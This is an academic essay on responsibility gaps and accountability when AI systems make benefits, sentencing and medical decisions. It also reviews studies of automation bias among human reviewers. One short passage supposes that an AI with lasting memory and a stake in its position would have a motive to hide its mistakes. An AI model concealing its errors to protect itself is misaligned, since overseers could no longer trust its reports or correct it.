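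The alternative is to see the machine as a tool people use to carry out their own decisions. Sparrow accepts in a later paper, *Robots and respect*, that the strongest argument from respect works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the people who send the weapon are using it to kill, what respect for the enemy requires becomes largely a matter of convention. If we see the claims system the same way, the agency refused the woman, whatever happened inside the software, and has to defend the refusal.

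### Whether anything has gone missing

A responsibility gap exists only if the machine has removed responsibility that would otherwise be there. Da Silva reports three conditions that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed for such a gap: something with at least a minimal capacity to act does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

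The third condition matters a great deal for the agency. An examiner with ten minutes for the woman's file might also have taken the missed appointments as a sign of recovery. If that was a reasonable mistake in the time he had, he was not to blame, and replacing him with a machine removes no accountability. If he had two hours and a telephone but never thought to ring her, he was to blame, and replacing him leaves a gap in accountability. How much accountability an AI system removes therefore depends on how well people were doing the job before, so the courtroom has more to lose than a badly overworked office.

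In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs challenges those who worry about these gaps to say more exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. The Cambridge chapter addresses the second question by examining the purposes of holding people responsible. One purpose is to prevent the next harm, which a programmer can often do by correcting the system, without anyone being penalized. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which, according to the chapter, people can do without a culprit, as they do at a funeral.

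Correcting the system does not compensate the woman, and the comparison with a funeral is weaker still. People also hold funerals for landslide victims, and a funeral does not imply that anybody did wrong. The woman has a complaint that a landslide victim does not, because a public body wrongly told her that she was not legally entitled to the money.

Other philosophers think the gap seems large because people look only for somebody to blame. According to Da Silva's summary, Daniel Tigard holds that some apparent gaps close once we count other practices, such as giving reasons. Da Silva replies that if there are several kinds of responsibility, there may also be several kinds of gap, and closing one need not close another. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of gap. Two are relevant to the woman's case, since nobody may be to blame for the refusal and she may be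 unable to get reasons for it from a public body. Explaining the ruling to her would close the second gap but not the first.

Oimann and Tollon suggest that the disagreement persists because the two sides start from different theories of responsibility. On one theory, whether a person is responsible depends on facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and our anger is at best a guide to those facts. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, it depends on our practice of holding one another responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who accepted the second theory and also believed in the gap. This makes sense, because a practice can change to cover new cases. But toddlers would not become responsible for their tantrums if most people began to blame them, so defenders of the second theory add that the reaction has to be fitting. They then have to say whether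 anger at a careful manager is fitting, which brings back the question of what she knew and controlled.

On the view that there is no gap, the woman has a claim against the managers if they were careless. The choice to use the system is also attributable to them, because they weighed the risks and thought them worth taking. If they were careful, she has nobody to blame, but she still has institutional accountability because the tribunal's power over the agency does not depend on anyone's fault.

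### Owing an answer without being at fault

A person may owe someone an answer even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), calls this "strict moral answerability". It arises when someone causes or contributes to a kind of harm they already had a duty to guard against. Williams's lorry driver is answerable despite his care, because every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people. Kiener thinks the child's parents may ask him what happened and that he owes them a reply, even if he can say only that he did his best and it was not enough. Shoemaker disagrees because he ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment, and the driver's judgment was sound.

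Kiener defends his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and cannot, you should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver can't bring the child back, so the next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part, explain what care he took and make clear that the child's life mattered to him. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would insult the parents. A critic might accept all this but say that the driver has only acquired a new duty to behave decently after an accident. Kiener admits that his argument is not decisive. The disagreement probably makes little difference to the parents, because the driver owes them the conversation on either account.

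When AI causes harm, strict answerability applies to a great many people. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, or make it sensible to ask somebody else first, but it does not remove the duty.

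By this standard the woman can demand answers from the engineers who chose the old files, the testers who never tried a relapsing illness and the manager who approved the launch. Perhaps she can also ask the hospital clerk who recorded "did not attend" without a reason. Kiener sees that this creates a different problem, because nobody has the time to hold all these people answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

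Victims may find it as frustrating when too many people are responsible as when nobody is. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The Cambridge chapter uses the disaster to show that many people can be responsible even when nobody can work out how much responsibility each one bears. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. Da Silva takes the same case from the philosopher Philip Pettit and treats it as a possible responsibility gap. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not penalise anyone as much as seemed appropriate. Everyone's small shares of fault did not add up to the responsibility that the deaths seemed to call for.

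Kiener had already proposed part of a solution in 2022. He argued that people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system has done just by declaring that they are. He was responding to Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who wanted military commanders to accept blame and punishment in advance for anything their autonomous weapons might do. Kiener objected that blame requires fault. A commander's consent cannot make her blameworthy if she has done nothing wrong, any more than announcing that you deserve hatred makes you deserve it, and if she has done wrong, people may blame her whether she consented or not.

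Answering for the harm is different because it does not require fault. Kiener compares taking on this responsibility to making a promise. If you promise to help someone, she can expect your help, and she can also insist on it or release you from giving it. Someone who has been harmed has a similar interest in being owed an explanation and an apology, and in deciding whether to let the matter drop. Kiener argues that only people who helped to build or use the system can take on this responsibility, because an apology from a stranger would mean little to the person harmed and might even offend her.

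Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. In the 2024 paper, Kiener replies that nobody has to, because the people who built and used the system were already answerable. One of them can volunteer to let the victim hold her answerable, and because she volunteers, nobody has singled her out unjustly. The two proposals fit together fairly well this way, but only if someone is willing to volunteer. Kiener would therefore make accepting answerability a condition of certain jobs.

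The benefits agency could adopt this now. Its operations director would accept, as part of her job, that she answers to everyone the system wrongly refuses. If half of the 3,000 errors were refusals, she would have to answer about six people every working day, so she would need help. The woman with the relapsing illness would have a particular person to question. The director could apologise, restore the benefit and have engineers remove the rule about appointments, and if she took the matter to heart, she would be showing personal ownership. Compensation for the unpaid rent would need a separate rule. Her promise to answer would not make her blameworthy, which Kiener thinks is no loss unless her answers reveal that someone was at fault.

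The director can say less about the original refusal. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that if nobody understands how an AI system reached a result, a human intermediary cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people used the system. The director can justify running the system, and if she reads the file herself, she can justify a new ruling. But she is in the same position on the first ruling as the new colleague who has picked up somebody else's file. Strict answerability therefore gives the woman an answer about the system, which is less than she would ask of a person who had decided her claim.

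### Tragic choices

John Danaher thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses decisions in which every option sacrifices something important. People cope with these decisions in different ways, all of which have drawbacks. Some pretend that there was no conflict. Others accept responsibility and may live with guilt and the anger of whoever lost out. Others pass the decision to another person, who then bears the burden. Danaher suggests that passing it to a machine may sometimes be better, since a machine would not feel guilt.

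The choice between two patients who need the same kidney fits this description. A doctor who has to choose may be troubled by the other patient's death for years, which is unfair if the reasons were balanced. Sparing her this is a benefit. But the dead patient's family may still want somebody to explain why he wasn't chosen. Somebody also decided how the system would weigh age against dependants, or decided to let it learn this from past cases. Those people made a tragic choice too, on behalf of a great many patients, and if nobody is accountable, they are excused along with the doctor.

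Danaher does not claim that every gap is welcome, and his argument does little to help the agency. The woman's claim was not a tragic choice, because the law said who should get the benefit and she qualified. The managers had faced a hard choice earlier, when they decided how much evidence the system would require. Requiring more means wrongly refusing more people, while requiring less means paying more people who do not qualify. The builders of Matthias's cancer program made a similar choice when they accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. People can make such a choice openly and defend it. A gap there would relieve the managers of a burden that comes with their job, and it would give the woman none of the five kinds of accountability.

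### Gaps in human control

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant object to the standard of human agency that the debate assumes. Matthias treats knowledge and control as conditions for responsibility that people normally meet but machines prevent them from meeting. Vallor and Vierkant draw on cognitive science to argue that people often fall short of both. The shoppers who chose among identical stockings, for instance, did not know what had influenced their choice. If such failings removed responsibility, responsibility gaps would be common in human life even without computers.

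Vallor and Vierkant prefer theories on which we hold people responsible in order to help them become better agents. A claimant who confronts the examiner about her missed appointments may teach him to telephone before he refuses the next person. He can learn this without knowing his own mind perfectly. These theories fit awkwardly with a claimant's anger about last year's refusal, since she is not trying to educate anybody, but they do explain why blaming imperfect people is worthwhile.

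They do think AI leaves a different kind of gap. People who hold one another responsible are vulnerable to one another. An examiner who has wronged a claimant can feel her anger, be ashamed in front of her and lose her good opinion. An AI system can seriously harm her, but nothing she says or feels can hurt it. The imbalance extends to the large organisations around these systems, which can affect her far more than she can affect them.

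This may be the best account of what people miss when a machine decides about them, and it fits Parsons and Rodman's claim that a doctor has a stake in the outcome. It also counts against many human decision-makers. An examiner who never meets claimants and never hears how their appeals went is hardly more vulnerable to the woman than the software is. If vulnerability is what matters, the agency gains little by returning the decisions to him. It would gain more by making the people who run the system meet those it has refused in person. Such meetings could secure answerability and encourage personal ownership, although somebody else would still have to order the agency to pay.

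### Whether the system itself could be accountable

The replies so far involve finding a human to hold accountable. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers think only humans can be held accountable for now, because AI systems lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons and what she calls higher-level intentionality, roughly having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Christian List is more open to machines being responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he points out that we already treat companies as responsible agents, though they aren't human. A company can face a morally important choice, judge the options on the evidence through its own procedures, and act on that judgment. List thinks an AI system might one day do the same, and could then be a responsible agent in its own right. He would allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if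 their designers had made them capable of this, or if some arrangement transferred liability to someone else.

The Cambridge chapter seems to require more. It says there is no point in holding something responsible unless other people's reactions can affect it, physically or mentally. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a dog meets it and still isn't responsible for the vase it knocks over with its tail. Present AI systems fail it, in the chapter's view, but future ones might not. If a scientist replaced your neurons one at a time with microchips that sent the same signals, it would be hard to say when you would stop feeling pain.

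Companies are a problem for this condition, because a company feels nothing either. If a company is still responsible, then responsibility does not require feeling, and a machine's lack of feeling does not rule it out. If a company is responsible only because its directors and staff can feel shame or lose their jobs, then List's analogy fails, since there are no people inside the software. The second reading seems closer to how sanctions work in practice. A fine changes what a company does because people in it care about the money. The agency could give its AI system a fund to compensate claimants, and the woman would be glad of the payment, but the fund would in effect be insurance paid for by the agency.

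It is also unclear what would count as a sanction for something that people can copy and reset. Suppose the agency runs forty copies of the model, and one of them refused the woman. Deleting that copy achieves nothing, because the other thirty-nine would have refused her too. Even if the agency deletes all forty, the developer probably has a backup. Resetting a copy erases any record it had of her case, and with it any chance that it could regret the refusal. Retraining might well fix the fault, but it is more like a repair than a sanction, because it would work equally well on a system that had no idea it had done anything wrong.

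A penalty is more than a repair only if the agent that made the wrong decision remembers it and then loses something it cares about. Developers might be able to build a system more like that, with a lasting memory and a stake in keeping its position. But it would then have a motive to hide its mistakes, as some doctors do when they fear a lawsuit. And if the Cambridge chapter is right that responsibility requires the capacity to be hurt, developers would have to create a system that can suffer in order to punish it.

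## Why a person should decide even when the AI would be right

Suppose a court has an AI system sentence the first-time offender with a dependent child. The system always passes the sentence an ideal judge would pass and gives equally good written reasons. A lying witness could fool even an ideal judge, so the state runs a fund that fully compensates anyone the court wrongs. The offender gets eighteen months in prison and accepts that the sentence is correct. Does she still have a complaint?

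The defendant can't complain that the system overlooked her child, or that nobody would be held accountable for a mistake. If she lacks anything, a more accurate system won't provide it, so a permanent ban on AI decisions has to be justified by cases like hers. Philosophers and legal scholars have suggested that she lacks a person who bears the burden of sentencing her, a court that answers to her, a sentence given for the right reasons, or a judge who could one day be a defendant too.

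### Bearing the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that the offender lacks recognition respect, the respect we owe every person simply as a person. The philosopher Stephen Darwall described it in 1977 and separated it from the esteem people earn by their character or achievements. A judge may think very little of an offender and still owe her recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that she is a person when deciding what to do with her. Susienka's argument runs roughly as follows:

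Premise 1: People in authority owe recognition respect to anyone whose life their decisions may change.

Premise 2: Showing this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for this particular person and face what it will do to her life.

Premise 3: An AI system cannot bear that weight, and an official who only reports its output does not.

Conclusion: Authorities who leave such decisions to AI fail to respect the people concerned, even when the decisions are correct.

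Susienka thinks a judge who rightly sends a mother to prison should feel the seriousness of doing it, and that we would have reason to worry about one who felt nothing. This matters more to her than whom to blame for mistakes. If the same unbiased system judged everyone, it would treat them alike, but no person would have recognised any of them.

Premise 2 requires more than Darwall's definition does. If legislators debated for months how automated sentencing would affect defendants, and designed the system accordingly, they would have given weight to the fact that defendants are persons. Susienka can reply that they considered defendants in general, whereas a judge has duties to the defendant in her courtroom, and a doctor to her own patient. This is a good reason for judges and doctors not to avoid duties they already have, but a weaker reason against a reform that openly changes the judge's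 job.

On Premise 3, Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Even if a machine could bear the weight of a decision, she doubts that people should pass that weight to something that does not have the obligations to us that we have to one another. Her argument therefore does not depend on predicting what machine minds will be like.

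The argument also assumes that a human decider will show the respect a machine cannot. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, challenges this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) quotes at length. He writes that in welfare offices and criminal courts with heavy caseloads, going before someone who judges you in a few minutes may be "fraught with indignity", because a powerful stranger hears about your failings and may simply dislike you. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might be easier on a person's dignity. He is probably right about some offices. A contemptuous official is worse than a machine, which cannot recognise the claimant as a person but cannot despise her either. But an offender is still better off with a judge who takes her seriously than with a machine, so Huq's point counts more against particular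 officials and working conditions than against Premise 2.

A harder objection is that the offender may not care about this recognition. Suppose a conscientious human judge would have misjudged her case and given her twenty-four months. Most people would give up a lot of recognition to be home with their child six months earlier. If the court owes this respect to her, it seems that she can decline it. Susienka more or less agrees, since she would let people choose an AI judge, for instance because courts in their country have a record of treating people like them unfairly. But then Susienka's argument supports a right to a human decision that the person may waive, which is weaker than a rule that AI may never decide.

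Susienka has another argument, which the offender cannot waive because it concerns the people who hand the decision over. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy fails when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to pass a cruel sentence herself must keep asking whether the law is right. She may protest or resign, and jurors may refuse to convict. If a machine passes the sentence, fewer people have to face that question. Legislators could still read reports on the machine's sentences, but a table of figures is easier to ignore than a woman in the dock. However, an offender who serves six extra months because a person decided could fairly object that the purpose of her sentence is not to keep judges in moral practice.

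### What a court owes besides the right result

The offender might not care what the judge feels and still expect certain things of a court. The legal philosopher Tasioulas sets out these expectations in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), starting with his opponents' strongest arguments. Some scholars favour AI judges because human judges apply the law so unevenly. In one study of American judges who received asylum applications at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as a human judge's did, however it reached them.

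Tasioulas uses a deliberately modest idea of the rule of law, taken from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. Laws should be general, public, clear, stable, consistent, possible to obey and not retroactive, and officials should act in line with them. The ideal AI system meets the last requirement perfectly. But Tasioulas argues that it matters that officials follow the published law because this lets people take the law into account when they decide how to act, and so respects their ability to act on reasons. He argues that a decider without this ability cannot fully respect it in others.

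Tasioulas takes his idea of that respect from Plato's *Laws*, which contrasts two doctors. One treats slaves, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The other treats free citizens, learns from them about the illness, teaches them what he can and prescribes nothing until they agree. Tasioulas thinks a court, like the citizens' doctor, should offer explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

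He uses "explainability" to mean that litigants can learn the legal reasons for a decision, and that the judge made the decision for those reasons. The program Lex Machina is apparently better than patent lawyers at predicting the results of American patent cases, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court let the program decide cases on that basis, its rulings might be correct, but the program would not be applying patent law. A second program could write a fine legal opinion for each ruling, but the reasons in the opinion would not have produced the ruling.

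Tasioulas thinks answerability requires commitment. A human judge has committed herself to the law and to her ruling as what the law requires, and litigants can value that even when they are sure she is wrong. He agrees that the people who built and installed an AI judge are answerable too, but they answer for the system to everyone it affects, much as the operations director of the benefits agency would, and nobody has committed to this offender's eighteen-month sentence as what the law requires.

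Reciprocity means that the judge and the offender reason about the same law and are both bound by it. The offender argues that she acted within the law or had some excuse, and the judge shows in his reasons that he took her arguments seriously.

Tasioulas cites some evidence that offenders want a person to decide. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm, and offenders might too if it would sentence them to eighteen months and the judge would sentence them to twenty-four.

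In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, doubts that explainability is what people would miss in automated decisions. She points out that juries don't explain their verdicts, yet the public accepts them. She suggests that the problem with automated decisions may be the absence of any human and moral framework. She thinks juries lack reciprocity as well, but Tasioulas sees the jury as a way of extending reciprocity to citizens with no legal training. If Stern is right about explanations, Tasioulas has to rely more on the judge being a fellow human being, which brings him close to Susienka.

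Another objection is that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. He answers that human judges could at least live up to these ideals, so we can hope for that from them but not from a machine. That hope does little for a litigant whose judge barely read the file, but the public can act on it by paying for more judges and insisting on better reasons. Tasioulas concedes that his argument does not rule out AI judges everywhere. Gains in consistency and speed may outweigh what litigants lose, and he expects the answer to differ between areas of law.

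### The right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a judge acquits an innocent man because they support the same football team. The verdict is right, but the man would have good reason to be disturbed if he found out. In a related argument about autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser held in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, so its choices would be defective even if they always matched those of a good human being.

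In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi turns this into an argument about courts. He imagines two creatures who can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The Martian works it out from the position of every particle in the universe, and the syntax monster from statistical patterns in existing texts. People make them judges, and the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's only true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to follow others. That explains the order but offers no justification for it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could ignore the order and keep his money.

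Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let the monster forecast the economy, because economists rely on correlations too. But a court ruling has to rest on something that could count in its favour, such as a rule or a precedent. He sets this standard very low to avoid the charge of idealising human judges. A judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's whim does. In his view, AI systems do not meet it, because any system that works from data, however advanced, only predicts what people would regard as correct.

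The low standard protects his argument from one objection, but if a tyrant's whim can meet it, it is hard to see why meeting it matters much. The offender would surely prefer the monster's correct eighteen-month sentence to one set by the tyrant's whim.

It is also doubtful that every AI system must fail. Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that a future system might understand the law it cites and even be conscious. If removing a section of the statute always changed such a system's ruling in just the way the section's meaning requires, it would be odd to say that the section played no part in the decision. He would answer that the system is still only making predictions, and that a prediction can match a rule without anybody following it. But a judge's reasoning also depends on brain cells that don't understand the law. He replies that conscious reasoning does not reduce to what brain cells do, whereas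 an algorithm does reduce to what its circuits do. Philosophers disagree about both claims, and his argument, which was meant to cover all future AI, needs both to be true.

He has a better point about cases with no single right answer, and it threatens the thought experiment itself. One ideal judge might give the offender eighteen months and another a suspended sentence, each for good reasons. There is then no single ideal sentence for a machine to match. Eighteen months is right partly because it came out of a procedure people can defend, in which someone weighed the reasons. A supporter of AI judges could reply that the public might adopt an automated procedure for such cases. But the public would have to defend that procedure openly, and could no longer do so just by pointing out that the machine is always right.

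Juries are also a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument, because jurors may convict for different reasons and never disclose them. He calls this a powerful objection and says he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, focus on the judge's position rather than the judge's reasoning. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, they hold that people who exercise judgment in a democracy should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects". A juror who convicts a thief, for example, could one day be on trial herself. This may make her take more care, but they think it has value even if verdicts do not improve, because citizens are then applying to one another rules they have all accepted for themselves. They would accept robot judges once robots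 can also be defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023) adds that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. An ideal AI system would still pass the same lighter sentence as a merciful judge, so they must mean that mercy is more than a lighter sentence, presumably because it has to come from someone who can imagine needing it.

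Judges already decide about people whose lives they will never share. A judge who owns her house outright may order an eviction. Asylum is the clearest case. A country does not normally deport its own citizens, so a judge who is a citizen will never face the refusal she issues. Defenders of role reversal can reply that a judge need only be subject to the law in general, as the asylum judge is, since she could still be tried for theft. That makes the requirement easier to meet but weakens the idea that she knows what she is doing to the person in front of her.

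Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, opposes AI judges but offers a different criticism. He argues that role reversal serves further ends, which a democracy with AI judges might secure in some other way. For example, the legislators who set the penalties and the engineers who built the system would have to appear before the same AI court as everyone else, so they would have a personal reason to care how harsh it was. Citizens would still rule themselves when they made the law but not when they applied it, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have to show that self-rule in applying the law matters separately.

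### A right to a better decision

Huq considered the main grounds for a right to a human decision by the government and found none of them sound. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a risk tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 of every 100 people it gives a 70% chance of reoffending do reoffend. Huq also requires the system to respect due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, describes the idea as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right.

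Some of Huq's points bear directly on Tasioulas's argument. Huq notes that officials often give no reasons for what they do, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also doubts that untrained defendants understand a criminal court any better than they would understand an algorithm. These are good reasons to think that courts and police fall short of Tasioulas's ideals, but they don't show that the ideals are mistaken, and people baffled by their own trials may be especially likely to defend them.

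Huq suggests that the wish for human contact may be a habit of our time, and that our children will find automated decisions ordinary. Even if they do, people can get used to a loss. Many citizens have got used to officials who never reply to letters, but those officials still owe them a reply.

The two sides are closer than they look. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but concedes that algorithms may do worse than people at fundamental choices between values. Susienka claims such a right only in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. Tasioulas claims only that something of value is lost when an AI decides. Susienka and Tasioulas both accept that an AI decision may sometimes still be the better option. The two sides differ more over what a single person can claim. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* presents Huq's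 right as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument, rather than to a correct decision. Huq worries that individual appeals to human officials can add errors, for instance if wealthy parents persuade them to raise low grades that their children deserved. On this view, the woman with the relapsing illness has little to complain about if the system that refused her performs well overall and its owners keep improving it. That seems to offer too little to someone legally entitled to the money.

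Calling an AI's decision "better" can also be misleading, because the AI may have answered a different question. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions tend to rely on what people can quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. An agency can easily automate the question of how many kilos a claimant can lift, but the legal question may be whether she could hold down a job. A system that answers the first question more accurately than every examiner does not necessarily make a better decision on the second.

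### From the courtroom to the claims office

The arguments do not carry equally well from the offender to the frail patient and the benefits claimant.

| What the person would lack | Sentencing | Treatment | Disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A judge who condemns her to her face | A doctor who knows her and faces the outcome with her | Little, if the examiner has ten minutes and never meets her |
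| An answerable decider | A trial in which both sides give reasons | A doctor who explains and asks for consent | Mostly an official who would answer her on appeal |
| The right reasons | A sentence based on law, if the system only predicts what judges do | Little in a survival forecast, more in the choice of what to aim for | Depends on whether the system applies the rules or predicts past rulings |
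| Role reversal | A judge who could in principle stand trial | A doctor who will probably be a patient one day | An examiner who could become disabled |

The case for a human decider is strongest in court, where officials can send an offender to prison by force and she has no say in the result. A patient can refuse treatment, so if she agrees after hearing a full explanation, she has made the decision herself, even if a machine proposed the treatment. She still needs somebody to explain it, as the citizens' doctor did in Plato, and to notice if she has agreed without understanding.

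For a claims office's simpler rules, the right-reasons argument may be a reason to buy a particular kind of software without being a reason to keep an examiner. Ebrahimi Afrouzi directs the argument at systems that work from correlations in data. An older kind of program, whose rules programmers write in advance, can refuse a claim because the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, and can cite that limit as the reason. Tasioulas mentions such programs as a possible answer to his worries about explanation, though not to those about answerability.

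Recognition matters most to claimants the agency refuses. Someone who gets the benefit she applied for is unlikely to complain that no one bore the weight of granting it. If half of the 100,000 claims plainly qualify, the agency could let an AI system grant those and give its examiners twenty minutes for each of the others instead of ten. Susienka's argument seems to allow this, since her examples, a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, are both decisions against the person. The support-only view does not, because the AI would be making decisions itself.

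The agency could go further and let the system refuse claims too, and give a human hearing to anyone who asks. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 claims takes nearly 17,000 hours a year, enough time for about 8,300 two-hour hearings. The people who asked would not always be those who most needed a hearing, as Huq's example of wealthy parents shows, so the agency would have to help sick and isolated claimants to ask. Susienka would presumably prefer that the agency hire enough examiners to hear everyone properly. If it can't afford them, giving one claimant in twelve a two-hour hearing probably shows more respect than spending ten minutes on every file.

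## Whether a human sign-off makes a decision accountable

In the claims office, an AI system has recommended refusing a claim, and an examiner has ten minutes to agree or disagree. Under the agency's rules, the decision is hers. According to Premise 3, a person with AI support can judge the case, have the claimant's trust and answer for the result. Whether this examiner can do those things depends on what she does in the ten minutes and what consequences she would face for disagreeing.

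Suppose the system is wrong about 3 claims in 100. In an eight-hour day she gets through 48 files and meets one or two errors. If she signed every file unread, she would still be right 97% of the time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system rarely fails. After a long run without trouble, they may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Improving the system therefore makes the examiner's job harder in one respect, because she has less reason to expect an error.

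Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after an override may let a bad output stand because they doubt they can explain their decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. For the examiner, that effort might be writing a page of reasons and getting a supervisor's approval.

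This problem is also a legal one for doctors, including the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule, because they may face a claim whether they accept or reject the AI's recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to make sure they can justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system produced it.

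A good test of any sign-off is whether the person signing can give reasons beyond the system's output. If an examiner refuses a claim only because the system recommended refusal, she can tell the claimant nothing more than the output already does.

### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on when advice counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information because it regarded its method as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

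EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and gives people extra rights when they face one. If SCHUFA was right, the applicant had no such rights against the only company that understood the score. The lender could not explain the score because it came from SCHUFA.

The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Two years earlier, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) had criticised laws of this kind because token human involvement seemed enough to avoid them. The ruling makes them harder to avoid this way, because the judges considered how the lender used the score rather than whether an employee had approved the letter.

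"Draws strongly" is still a loose test. A judge may draw strongly on a DNA match and still decide the verdict herself, because a good alibi could change her mind. With the loan, almost nothing else could change the result. That case involved two separate companies, but we can also ask whether anything in the claims office's file could lead the examiner to reject the recommendation, and whether she would find it.

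### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias suggest that she often would not. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

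Real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on the ratings, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often reviewers make mistakes in a clinic. But they show that experts can abandon a judgment they are able to make.

People also seem to look less carefully when the machine flags nothing. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and used deliberately difficult cases. But a claims examiner is in much the same position if the system's summary of the file leaves out the specialist's letter.

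Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave sound advice. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

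Some of this happens with human advice too. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed a human expert had given it. A junior doctor who signs whatever the consultant suggests isn't exercising judgment either, but unlike a machine, the consultant can explain the advice and share the blame for it.

The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier research on time pressure gave conflicting results. Giving examiners more time per file may therefore not be enough to make them independent. The paper also describes a way to measure the bias by counting the cases in which someone first reached the right answer and then gave it up for the machine's wrong one. An agency that records only final decisions cannot tell how often its examiners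 do this.

Judges often depart from a risk tool's recommendations instead of rubber-stamping them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Green reports evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So even when a person is in charge and the decision is attributable to them, it can still be unjust.

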